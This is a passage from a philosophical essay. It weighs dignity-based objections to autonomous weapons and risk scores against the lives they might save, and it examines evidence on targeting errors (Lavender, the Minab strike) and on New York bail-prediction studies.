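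A critic can still defend a narrower principle, that nobody may be killed on purpose unless another person has judged that this individual may be killed. The road planner and the transplant committee kill nobody on purpose, and an officer approves the air strike, so the critic can accept all three and still reject the machines. Shelling a trench remains a difficulty, because no officer judges the men in it one by one. The narrower principle also protects only the 200 fighters, and perhaps the labourer whose pipe looks like a rifle, but not the civilians who die because they live beside a target.

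A courtroom risk score, like the liver score that ranks patients for transplants, determines what happens to a named person. But the risk score can put him in jail, while a patient who comes second on the transplant list has had nothing done to him. Accepting the transplant list therefore does not commit anyone to accepting the risk score.

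## How many lives dignity can outweigh

Even if an army wrongs people by letting a machine decide to kill them (premise 3), the critics still have to show that avoiding this wrong is worth ten more civilian deaths in the district (premise 4). Absolutists hold that no number of lives could justify the wrong. On the threshold view, the army must refuse the machines unless refusal would lead to enough additional deaths. Others treat the wrong as one harm to weigh against the deaths. On the weakest view, the wrong matters only as a tiebreaker, so the army should prefer its crews if they would kill no more civilians than the machines.

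Spector's *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology* sorts ways of settling conflicts between rights along similar lines. It calls balancing and thresholds "scalar", unlike other structures such as hierarchies. Absolutism and tie-breaking both look like hierarchies, since absolutists rank dignity above any number of lives, and those who use dignity only to break ties rank a single life above any amount of dignity.

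### Refusing whatever the cost

Heyns argued in his UN report that the absolute position holds if machine killing is inherently wrong. Asaro also takes the absolute position, as do Rosert and Sauer. The district case is a mild test because only ten lives are at stake. Suppose instead that enemy guns have begun shelling a town and will kill 5,000 residents before any human crew can reach them. Autonomous weapons nearby could destroy the guns, killing the 40 gunners and nobody else. An absolutist would have to leave the weapons switched off.

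The philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore discuss disasters of this kind in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). Their stock example is a hidden nuclear device that will kill up to a million people unless somebody tortures an innocent person. Some absolutists accept the deaths, in line with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Many other people think a theory that forbids the torture must be wrong for that reason. Anyone who would allow the torture will find it hard to be an absolutist about the machines, because they would have to explain why an interrogator may torture an innocent person but an accurate machine may not kill 40 gunners.

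Absolutists have a good reply to the charge that they don't care about the 5,000. A constraint forbids people to do certain things, but it doesn't require them to minimise how often those things happen. On the strict version that Rawling describes in *Deontology*, you may not intentionally kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop others from killing many more. A police officer who refuses to shoot a bystander, even to stop a gunman from killing five hostages, accepts the greater harm without contradicting herself, because she never undertook to minimise deaths.

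An absolutist can say the same about the town, where the enemy gunners do the killing. Absolutism is therefore easier to defend in the town, where it results in 5,000 deaths, than in the district, where it results in ten.

### When the army's own crews do the killing

Defenders of constraints describe several ways to be involved in a death without killing in the forbidden sense. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Alexander and Moore include failing to prevent a death, helping another person who causes it, diverting an existing threat from many people to a few, and hastening a death that was already about to happen. A commander who sends his crews into the district does none of these. His soldiers act on his orders and for his purposes, and the civilians face no threat from the army until he gives the order. The nearest parallel is the runaway trolley, which a bystander can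 divert from a track with five workers on it to a track with one. Choosing the machines is like diverting the trolley from 30 people to 20, except that the army also set the trolley moving.

A dispute about the death penalty shows how much this matters. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter enough murders, the state may be morally required to carry them out. In *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, the legal scholar Carol Steiker replied that the state has special duties, but that murders it fails to deter are still not morally equivalent to its own executions. An army that refuses the machines cannot use this reply, because it would kill the ten civilians itself.

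Steiker also stresses that an execution is a purposeful killing, and a critic of the machines might try to use this point. Under the doctrine of double effect, one may sometimes knowingly cause, as a side effect, some evils that one may never intend as an end or a means. The army kills the fighters on purpose but does not aim at the civilians, so perhaps it may accept ten unintended deaths to avoid 200 intended wrongs.

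But the army intends to kill the fighters whichever force it sends, and the critic agrees that it may. The alleged wrong is that no person judged them, and the commander doesn't intend that. He sends the machines because they are accurate, and he wouldn't object if they could also regard the fighters as people. On this description, the indignity is as much a side effect as the civilian deaths. The critic can answer that letting a machine decide is the means the commander chooses. It is hard to separate a means from its side effects, so I would not rely much on the doctrine to support either side.

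Constraints usually apply over time as well. A man may not break a promise today merely to keep himself from breaking five next year. The commander's choice differs here too, because he gives a single order and both of his options kill people. If he owes the fighters a human judgment and the civilians every feasible precaution, either order breaks a duty. Kant called a conflict of duties inconceivable, but if both of these duties were absolute, the commander could not fight at all, even with a just cause. To let him send the crews, an absolutist has to rank the duty to the fighters above the duty to the civilians. An absolutist cannot get that ranking from the idea of a constraint, because both groups can claim the protection of one.

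### A limit that gives way

Moore is not an absolutist. According to Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore holds that one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that if the number is large enough one may, and perhaps must. His view would presumably let the army use the machines to save the town. But ten lives probably fall below any plausible threshold, so in that case the army would have to send its crews into the district. Leveringhaus seems to hold a similar view, since he thinks giving up human agency requires a strong justification but allows that saving enough lives could provide one.

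Alexander, Moore's co-author, is a critic of thresholds. According to Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, his basic worry is that they are ad hoc and arbitrary, foreign to the theory and added in desperation to save it from counterexamples. Why should the limit be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000? Any exact figure also produces strange results just below it. Suppose the threshold for using the machines is 1,000 lives and refusing them would cost 999. The commander must refuse, and 999 people die. But if he first ordered one more civilian into the danger zone, he could send the machines and save all 1,000.

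The lack of an exact figure does not refute the threshold view. Nobody can name the precise amount of alcohol that makes driving wrong, yet it is wrong to drive drunk and fine to drive after one sip of wine. Alexander has a deeper worry, which is why saving 1,000 lives can justify an act when saving 999 cannot. One answer is that the lives counted all along, and it took 1,000 to outweigh a strong but finite reason against the act. That answer makes sense, but it turns the threshold view into the weighing view with a large weight on the wrong.

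Whether refusal reaches the threshold also depends on what counts as a single choice. If the army fights 500 battles like the one in the district, refusing the machines leads to 5,000 more deaths, as many as in the town. A commander who decides battle by battle never reaches the threshold, while a minister who sets the policy for the whole war does. It would be odd if the right answer depended on which of them made the decision. Steiker says that people who believe in a threshold need not support the death penalty, even if it has a substantial deterrent effect. Someone could similarly reserve the threshold for sudden catastrophes and not count a steady loss of ten lives at a time toward it, but those deaths matter just as much as deaths in a catastrophe.

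Over 500 battles, the machines would also make 110,000 killing decisions instead of 220. On what Alexander and Moore call a sliding scale, the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. If the threshold also rose in step with the number of wrongs, the answer for the war would match the answer for the battle. But they think it can perhaps be shown that a sliding scale permits the same acts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to one's own wrongdoing, so this approach would also lead back to weighing.

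### What weight the wrong would need

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defend the weighing position. They say their objection always counts against the weapons, but enough accuracy could outweigh it. Sparrow wants a treaty that treats the weapons as evil in themselves, but he ends by saying that states will have to ask whether the ethical case for the treaty is worth the military advantage they would give up. He also says the case for the weapons depends partly on how much consequences weigh against duties in war, which he does not try to settle.

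We can use the district example to calculate how bad the wrong must be to justify refusal. Let *d* be the badness of one death, and let *w* be the extra badness of a death that a machine decides. The crews kill 230 people and the machines 220, so refusing the machines adds 10*d* and avoids 220*w*. Refusal is justified only if 220*w* is greater than 10*d*, so *w* must exceed *d*/22, or about 4.5 per cent of the badness of a death. How bad one thinks an enemy fighter's death is does not affect this threshold, because the same 200 fighters die either way.

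The result changes if the machines wrong only some of their victims. If they wrong only the 200 fighters, *w* must exceed *d*/20. If they wrong only the 20 civilians, it must exceed *d*/2. The table gives the percentage of *d* that *w* must exceed to justify refusing more and less accurate machines, assuming that the crews always kill 30 civilians.

| Civilians the machines save | Deaths the machines decide | If they wrong everyone they kill | If they wrong only the fighters | If they wrong only the civilians |
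|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 220 | 4.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 210 | 9.5% | 10% | 200% |
| 30 | 200 | 15% | 15% | No weight is enough |

If the machines wrong fighters, even a fairly small wrong can justify refusing them. Even a faultless machine should not be used if being killed by one makes death more than 15 per cent worse. If the machines wrong only civilians, the wrong needed to justify refusal rises quickly as they save more civilian lives. Once they save 15 of the 30 civilians, the wrong would have to be as bad as death itself.

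Even a weight of *d*/22 means that letting a machine decide 22 deaths is as bad as one additional person dying. A critic who accepts this weight has to be willing to let a bystander die so that 22 people who will die either way are killed by human decision.

These figures also assume that the crews commit no comparable wrong. If they give proper consideration to only half of their victims, they commit 115 wrongs, so refusing the machines avoids only 105, and *w* must exceed about 9.5 per cent of *d* to justify refusal. If they give it to none, they commit 230 wrongs and the machines 220, so the army should send the machines however grave the wrong is.

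### Whether the wrongs add up

The more fighters the machines would kill, the smaller the wrong in each death needs to be to justify refusing them. If the civilian deaths stay at 30 and 20 but the district holds 2,000 fighters, the machines decide 2,020 deaths, and a wrong worth half of one per cent of a death in each case is enough. With only 20 fighters, each wrong would have to be worth a quarter of a death. The same ten civilians are at stake in both cases, and they could fairly ask why their claim to the safer weapon should shrink as the enemy's numbers grow.

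One response, familiar from contractualism, is that wrongs to different people do not add up. If we compare only the worst thing that happens to any one person on each side, *w* has to exceed *d*, which few critics would claim. But as Alexander and Moore point out, if wrongs do not add up across people, it seems that harms don't either, since no one suffers all ten deaths. Someone who refuses to add up the wrongs to the fighters therefore cannot count the ten lives as a total against the critic. Simpson and Müller avoid this difficulty because they defend the machines by comparing the risk to each civilian, not the total number of deaths.

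Most people seem to want something like the compromise that Scanlon considered. They would save five strangers over one, but would not let a person die to cure a million headaches. On this view, small complaints never add up to a death, however many people have them, but serious ones do, so the choice depends on how serious the wrong to each fighter is. If it is nearer to a headache, the number of fighters doesn't matter and the army should send the machines. If it is half as bad as death, wronging 200 fighters is as bad as 100 deaths, and the case for refusing is overwhelming. Critics therefore have to show that the machines would wrong each person gravely, not just that they would wrong many people. The arguments about regard and contempt give little idea of how grave the wrong is.

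### Lives first and dignity second

Kahn comes close to the tie-breaking position. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, he distinguishes basic from non-basic dignity. Torture, rape and enslavement violate basic dignity because they seriously damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life. His example of a non-basic violation is bigotry over someone's sexual orientation. Under his "Priority Hypothesis", someone who can prevent either a basic or a non-basic violation, but not both, must prevent the basic one. He describes this ranking as approximately lexical. In a strictly lexical ranking, non-basic violations would matter only when the options were equal in basic ones.

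Kahn classes the failure to protect civilians as basic and the contempt that a machine attack may express for fighters as non-basic, on the grounds that the contempt does not itself stop the fighters from living as human beings. This test looks unreliable for people who are about to die. A man with a minute to live has almost no self-directed life left to damage, so nearly any humiliation in that minute would count as non-basic, including some that most people would call atrocious. Kahn may still be right about the machines, but he needs a better reason for the ranking.

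A strict ranking also has an extreme consequence. An army would have to use a machine that decided 100,000 deaths in a war if doing so would save one civilian, even if each of those deaths involved a real wrong. Kahn's word "approximately" leaves him room to avoid this, though he does not say how much room.

In practice the tie-breaker would decide more cases than it might seem, because armies cannot predict civilian deaths exactly. If planners expected 30 deaths from the crews and 29 from the machines, the difference would be far smaller than the error in either estimate. A strict ranking would still require the army to send the machines, to save one expected life. Under a more sensible version, the army would treat this as a tie and send the crews, as it would in every battle where it lacked good evidence that its machines were safer.

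## Checking the claim that the machine is more accurate

In the district, the army knows by stipulation that its machines would kill 20 civilians and its crews 30. To find this out, a real army would have to decide what counts as an error and learn afterwards who the dead were. It would have to compare the machines with the crews it would otherwise send, under the conditions in which it would send them. It would also have to ask whether owning the machines would lead it to attack more often. Until this is done, nobody knows whether more people die when a commander refuses the machines.

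### What counts as an error

Software that picks out 100 men as fighters and is wrong about ten of them has an error rate of 10 per cent. If the army bombs all 100 at home, and each bomb also kills three relatives, the strikes kill the ten misidentified men and 300 relatives, or 310 civilians in all. If the software had identified every man correctly and the army had bombed nobody in place of the ten, those men and their 30 relatives would have lived, but the other 270 civilians would still have died. One can therefore infer little about civilian deaths from a misidentification rate without knowing how many bystanders each strike kills.

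The error rate also depends on which targets the army chooses. An army that attacks 200 doubtful targets and gets 20 wrong can halve its error rate by also attacking 200 tanks in open desert, but it has still made 20 mistakes. Similarly, Heyns argues that a clean record in places without civilians does not show that a machine can tell civilians from fighters, because the person who chose the place made that judgment. A fair test would send crews and machines against similar targets in similar places.

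### Learning who the dead were

Waymo can compare its driverless cars with human drivers because a crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report. Air strikes are harder to check because they may leave only rubble, in territory the attacker does not control. American officers estimate civilian deaths before planned strikes, but a 2018 study reported by Defense Daily found that nobody had ever calibrated these estimates against what happened. The military's Joint Staff had called for such checks in 2010.

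Poor records can undermine both a machine's training and the test of its accuracy. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes a review of software that Israel used in the 2021 fighting in Gaza. The developers had plenty of examples of targets, but the military had not kept the cases its analysts looked at and rejected, so the training was biased. An evaluator with only those records could not work out how often the software raised a false alarm. Courts have a similar gap in their records, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

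A difference in civilian deaths may also be due to luck. If 30 civilians die in one battle and 20 in a similar one, the second force may not be any safer. Two equally dangerous forces would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five, even if each death were independent. Real deaths come in clusters, since one bomb can kill a family, and this makes large gaps by chance more likely. To have a good chance of telling a 5 per cent error rate from a 10 per cent one, an army would need to know the outcomes of about 430 strikes by each force.

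### Fewer errors per strike, more errors in all

A more accurate weapon can kill more civilians if an army uses it to carry out more strikes. Suppose an army's crews carry out 200 strikes and hit the wrong target in 10 per cent of them, or 20 strikes. With machines, the army hits the wrong target in only 5 per cent of strikes but carries out 1,000, so it hits the wrong target 50 times. The machines would hit fewer wrong targets than the crews only if the army used them for fewer than 400 strikes.

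This does not always count against the machines. The 800 additional strikes might end the war sooner or replace a barrage that would have killed more people. Much depends on who the additional targets are. An army with few strikes available will usually use them on commanders and heavy weapons. Once it has many, it may also attack people whose deaths gain it little, and proportionality allows fewer civilian deaths for a smaller gain. The district example avoids the problem by fixing the number of fighters killed at 200.

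Israel's use of AI shows why the number of strikes matters. The commander of its intelligence Unit 8200 at the time had argued for a machine that would remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. He saw the slowness of human analysts as a defect, but it also limited how many people the army could kill by mistake.

### How often soldiers get it wrong

Arkin's evidence about human soldiers includes US Army mental-health surveys from Iraq. In the 2006 survey, 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which the survey defined as stealing, damaging property needlessly, or hitting or kicking someone (Sara Wood, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, 2007). The general who presented the results said that troops with hostile attitudes had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with that 10 per cent.

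The misconduct survey cannot show how often a crew kills the wrong person, because it counted soldiers rather than attacks and its definition of mistreatment did not include shooting anyone. *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007) reports that officials chose the units with the most combat exposure. The figure may therefore overstate misconduct across the whole force, although those units may resemble the crews that an army would send into the district.

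The survey's findings on whether troops report wrongdoing matter more for comparing crews with machines. Jelinek reports that fewer than half of Marines, and only a little more than half of soldiers, would report a member of their unit for killing or wounding an innocent civilian. If so, official records understate human wrongdoing. A machine that logged every shot would leave a more complete record, so comparing the two sets of records would make the crews look better than they are.

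The survey also bears on the argument that a soldier, unlike a machine, can regard his victim as a person. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Some of the others may have answered neutrally, and respondents may not act on the attitudes they report. But a critic who prefers human crews because they have regard for others cannot assume that they do. Stress seems to make matters worse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant. This somewhat supports Arkin's hope that machines, which do not suffer from stress, would behave better.

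The best figures on mistaken killings come from Afghanistan. CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US military, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused there to misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. People evidently make the same mistake that the machines make with the district's labourers.

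This figure is a share of the harm, not an error rate, because it leaves out all the attacks that hit the right people. It does help to show how many deaths better identification could prevent. If misidentification caused the same share of the crews' 30 civilian deaths in the district as it did in Afghanistan, it would account for 15. Machines that improved on the crews only in identifying people would have to prevent two-thirds of those 15 deaths to bring the total down to 20. To prevent the other 15, the army would need smaller bombs or stricter limits on accepted harm, and it could give either to its crews.

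### Lavender's 10 per cent

The best-known error rate for a machine in war is that of Lavender, an Israeli targeting aid. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it as a tool that rates people in Gaza by their suspected links to armed groups, so that the army can label them as targets. People approve and carry out the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. Most public information about it comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call for an April 2024 investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The Israeli military denies that Lavender is an AI system for identifying militants and calls it "simply a database", according to The Conversation.

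In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites reports of a 10 per cent error rate and 37,000 potential targets. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The investigation's sources said that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct, so the army measured its tool against its own intelligence. The check tested whether a man belonged to an armed group, but belonging to Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

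Other errors fall outside the 10 per cent. According to IMEMC's summary of the investigation, software miscounted the civilians in each household, some bombs hit homes when the intended target was not there, and the army raised the number of civilians it would accept killing in a strike. The last was a human decision, and a more accurate machine would have carried it out too. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, says that in some of the most shocking cases of AI-enabled harm to civilians, people planned the harm and the software worked as they intended.

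The 10 per cent figure cannot support the lives-saved argument without a figure for human analysts working through the same population. According to Ynet, one officer told reporters that he found Lavender more reliable than soldiers on the ground because the machine was objective, while "we all lost people on October 7". He may have been right, since grieving soldiers may well judge badly. But he was giving his impression of individual judgments, not comparing the results of the whole campaign.

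Critics think the army used the software mainly to attack more targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes Renic and Schwarz as saying that "target expansion, not refinement" is the purpose of such systems. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that speed mattered more than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. Sylvia (2025) reached the same conclusion a year later and noted that the army still had not allowed access. Without it, Lavender's record cannot show that machines save lives. The reports also do not settle whether human analysts would have done better with the same bombs and the same limits on civilian deaths.

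### A school in Iran

A recent case of misidentification involved both people and software. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, reports that the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound and that the targeting database still listed it as a military site. Walls had separated the school from the base since about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database.

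The error then passed through Maven, software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan attacks. Maven cut much of the staff's work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if the school had been the only mistake, an error rate of one in 1,000 would have meant more than 150 deaths. An army has to count deaths as well as wrong targets to know how many civilians it kills.

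The accounts differ on how much the software contributed. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag stale information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that the targeting platform did contain such warnings and that people ignored them for "expediency". Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

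Human planners working from the same database might have made the same mistake more slowly. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who review risks to civilians, and none of them looked at the site. Minab is therefore good evidence that a faster process needs better checks, but not that software identifies targets worse than people do. It also shows how hard it can be to establish the facts after a strike. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports that the group, which documents civilian deaths, published the names and ages of the dead, while the Pentagon had released no findings five months later. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

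### What machines can do now

Between 2013 and 2017, critics doubted that machines could recognise a surrender or judge proportionality at all. Heyns wrote in 2017 that it was difficult to see how programmers could translate notions like "common sense" and "good faith" into software. Engineers no longer have to write such rules by hand, because today's systems learn from examples. The most advanced can discuss in ordinary language whether a man in a described scene is surrendering. Testing is now needed to find out whether a weapon can recognise a surrender through smoke while the enemy tries to deceive it.

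The systems in use have found and ranked targets quickly. A former military leader told the NZ Herald that Israeli software does a week's work in 30 minutes, comparing years of satellite images and picking out small changes that may indicate a buried rocket launcher. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has added a function to Maven since the Minab strike that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and it has caught some anomalies. Neither report includes an error rate. Conroy thinks autonomous weapons can be highly reliable in a narrow range of tasks, such as a ship's close-in defence, but warns that systems based on machine learning can be very unreliable. She wants tests built around the facts that matter in the law of war.

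Such tests would have to include an enemy who adapts, because a system can do well on recorded footage and fail once people learn what it looks for. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a trial in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the system detected none of them. An enemy might also trick a machine into attacking civilians.

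By November 2026 there were growing reports of armies testing and deploying autonomous weapons, according to an Amnesty International official in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026). Deployment shows that an army finds a weapon useful, not that the weapon spares civilians. In *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, CNA analysed more than 2,000 cases, identified 12 ways in which civilians come to harm, and thought AI could at least partly reduce all of them. This is a reason to build and test AI tools, including ones that warn human crews, but it does not measure what any tool has achieved.

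### Who has to prove it

The army that wants to use the machine should have to show that the machine is safer, because the army chooses the weapon and holds the strike records that outsiders would need to check the claim. Its suppliers also have reason to exaggerate. Crootof argues that this makes Anthropic's admission that its AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons especially credible. Anthropic is known for caution and may gain something from such an admission, but it also lost government business over it.

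Heyns goes further and demands that machines face closer scrutiny than the average soldier, although he allows that the objective standards may stay the same. He argues that more control brings more responsibility. He compares the machines with medical specialists, from whom the law expects more skill than from general practitioners, and with airlines, which have to be safer than road traffic. He also mentions that the public tolerates human error more readily, but this is a weaker reason, because a civilian killed by a tired soldier suffers the same harm as one killed by a machine.

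A better reason for closer scrutiny is that every copy of the machine's software has the same flaws. A soldier who mistakes every metal pipe for a rifle endangers the people near him, but software that makes this mistake endangers people wherever the army uses it. The army should therefore demand more evidence before it relies on the machine, but that doesn't mean demanding that the machine kill far fewer civilians than the crews would. If good evidence shows that it would kill 29 where they would kill 30, the difference still counts in its favour.

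The worse the consequences if the claim is wrong, the more evidence planners need. Suppose they think the machines will kill 20 civilians if they work as promised and 60 if they do not, while the crews would kill 30. The machines have the lower expected death toll only if the planners are more than 75 per cent confident that they will work. If failure would mean 40 deaths, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The crews' figure of 30 also needs checking, since armies have seldom checked their own estimates.

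If the machines really are safer, ten more civilians die in each battle like the one in the district that the army fights with crews while it waits for proof. An army could shorten the wait by running the machines alongside its crews without letting the machines fire, recording whom they would have attacked and investigating the cases where machine and crew disagreed. This would not show how fighters and civilians would behave once the machines began to shoot, so the first real use should be small. Outsiders should be able to see the records.

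## Predictions that outperform judges in bail decisions

Courts can check a forecast more easily than armies can, because when a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court soon learns whether he came back, and police records show whether he was arrested again. Researchers have used these records to test whether using a risk score would lead to better decisions than judges make. Much of the later work builds on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of New York City.

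### What the New York simulations found

The researchers used more than 500,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had decided whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. They built their model from decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants into groups by a series of questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and predicts that new defendants in each group will miss court at the same rate as past ones. The researchers added many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model used only information that the judge also had at the hearing, excluding race and ethnicity.

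The model predicted the chance that a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest of the 2017 working paper of the same name, explains that this risk was the only legal basis for bail decisions in the city's non-felony cases.

To turn forecasts into decisions, the researchers ranked defendants by predicted risk and simulated a court that jailed the highest-risk defendants first. When the simulated court jailed as many people as the judges had, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent. When it kept crime at the judges' level, it jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people. A court could choose either gain or some of each, but not both in full.

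"Crime" is a misleading word for the outcome in these headline figures. According to the digest, missed court dates fell by 24.7 per cent and other crimes by 11.1 per cent. The saving in jail places also assumes a constant rate of missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues did find reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, but anyone who quotes them as promising a quarter less crime is mostly describing a fall in missed court dates.

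Even so, the possible reduction in jailing is large. If a court jails 1,000 defendants, a 41.9 per cent cut means 419 fewer people in jail awaiting trial. Anyone who refuses the score on grounds of dignity would have to defend keeping up to that many in jail. As in the district, this is a net figure. The judges released about half of the defendants in the riskiest 1 per cent, and those defendants missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants overall. The model would have jailed them, including some who would have come back to court.

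### Defendants whose behaviour nobody sees

Outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges release, which statisticians call the selective-labels problem. It matters because judges may know things that the records omit. Suppose a man tells the judge that he plans to leave the state, and she jails him. His records resemble those of hundreds of released defendants who returned for trial, so a model trained on released defendants would classify him as safe. A simulation that released him and assumed he would behave like the others would count his release as a success, despite his plan to leave.

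Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. In New York, cases are assigned almost at random among judges who work the same shifts in the same courtroom, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 104 miss court. By jailing 100 more people, the strict judge prevents 31 missed court dates.

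The model can then rank the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. Court records show whether the 100 it rates riskiest missed court, because they were free. If 45 of them did, jailing all 100 would have left 90 missed dates, 14 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same 200 people in jail. Jailing only the riskiest 60 would have matched the strict judge's 104 missed dates if 31 of those 60 missed court. With so few defendants, chance could easily produce a gap of 14, but many of New York's judges heard thousands of cases.

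This method, called contraction, requires no guess about anyone in the comparison. But even the lenient judge jailed 100 people, and nobody knows how many of them would have missed court, so the total if she had released all 1,000 of her defendants is between 135 and 235. A simulation that ranks all the city's defendants afresh would release some people whom every judge would have jailed, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. The 41.9 per cent figure is therefore less certain than the finding that the model is better than strict judges at choosing which additional people to jail.

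Later researchers have not solved this problem. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method for filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. For jailed defendants, a forecast can be compared only with the judge's decision, which is not evidence that the defendant would have fled.

### Giving the judges the benefit of the doubt

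A judge might also care about something besides attendance, and so jail someone the model rates as safe. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, used the same city's records to test whether any reasonable aims, together with any private information, could explain the judges' decisions.

They assume that each judge weighs the harm of jailing someone who would have returned to court against the harm of releasing someone who would not. That trade-off sets the highest risk she will accept. She may set the limit differently for different groups, for instance by age and race, and she may know things about each defendant that are not in the data. But within one group, if her forecasts are accurate, she should release nobody above her limit and jail nobody below it.

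Suppose that among defendants of one race who are older than 25, a judge releases many from the highest-risk band, and 45 per cent of them miss court. In the lowest-risk band she releases 90 of 100, and two miss court. A more lenient judge releases 98 of 100 similar people, and three miss court. Even if the two people the lenient judge jailed would also have missed court, the total would be only five in 100. So at most three of the ten people the first judge jailed would have missed court, a risk of 30 per cent or less. Private information about the defendants cannot explain why she accepted a 45 per cent risk from some people and refused a risk of at most 30 per cent from others in the same group.

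Rambachan and Ludwig ran a version of this test on the 25 judges who heard the most cases, each at least 5,000. At least five of them made systematic mistakes about who would miss court, usually by treating safe and risky defendants too much alike. In simulations, replacing those judges with a statistical rule produced results at least as good under a range of assumptions about how bad jail is compared with a missed court date.

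The test is designed to catch only clear inconsistencies, so passing it does not show that a judge forecasts well. It can also wrongly flag a judge. If she is deliberately lenient towards married defendants and the records omit marriage, for example, her decisions may look like errors. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this, so they repeated the test with different assumptions about what judges care about.

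Their cases also end in 2013. In 2019 New York changed the conditions under which judges may set bail, so neither study can show how much a model would improve on judges working under the new rules. The estimated reduction of 41.9 per cent is relative to judges working under the old ones.

### The case for adopting the forecasts

The argument for adoption begins with the people in jail, who can lose a job or a home after a few weeks in a cell. If a court can hold fewer of them without more missed court dates, it needs a good reason not to. A court worried mainly about victims could instead hold as many people as before and use the same forecasts to better choose whom to hold.

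Another benefit of a model is consistency, because it gives the same forecast for the same facts. In the example of the two judges, one would jail 100 of the same 1,000 people and the other would jail 200, so for about 100 of them, liberty depends on which judge they are randomly assigned. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance digest, a judge's decisions may also vary with things like the defendant's demeanour, and may be inconsistent from one defendant to the next. But a model's flaws, like those of a weapon's software, would also recur wherever a court used it.

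Those who value dignity should be troubled that a defendant's release can depend on which judge he happens to get. If one judge jails a defendant whom another would have released, a person has considered his case, but it is hard to tell him that this consideration justified the result.

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit, administers the city's own release assessment. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* reports preliminary data in which the tool's recommendations matched how likely defendants were to return to court. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the tool beats the judges, who might have matched the outcomes just as well. The simulated gains also assume that judges follow the forecast, but they often depart from it.

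### Arrest is a poor stand-in for crime

A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the records show only whether police arrested him. Suppose that 10 per cent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime. Police catch three in ten of the offenders in one neighbourhood and six in ten in the other, where they patrol more heavily. A model trained on arrests would rate defendants from the second neighbourhood as twice as risky, because 6 per cent of them are arrested, compared with 3 per cent in the first. It would also look accurate when tested, because the test would use the same arrest records.

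One remedy is to predict convictions. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* uses them because a conviction means a court has found the person guilty, whereas police may arrest someone wrongly or on mere suspicion. The researchers accept that their model therefore misses crimes that go undetected or never lead to a conviction. Predicting convictions also does not correct for uneven patrols, since police have to catch offenders before a court can convict them.

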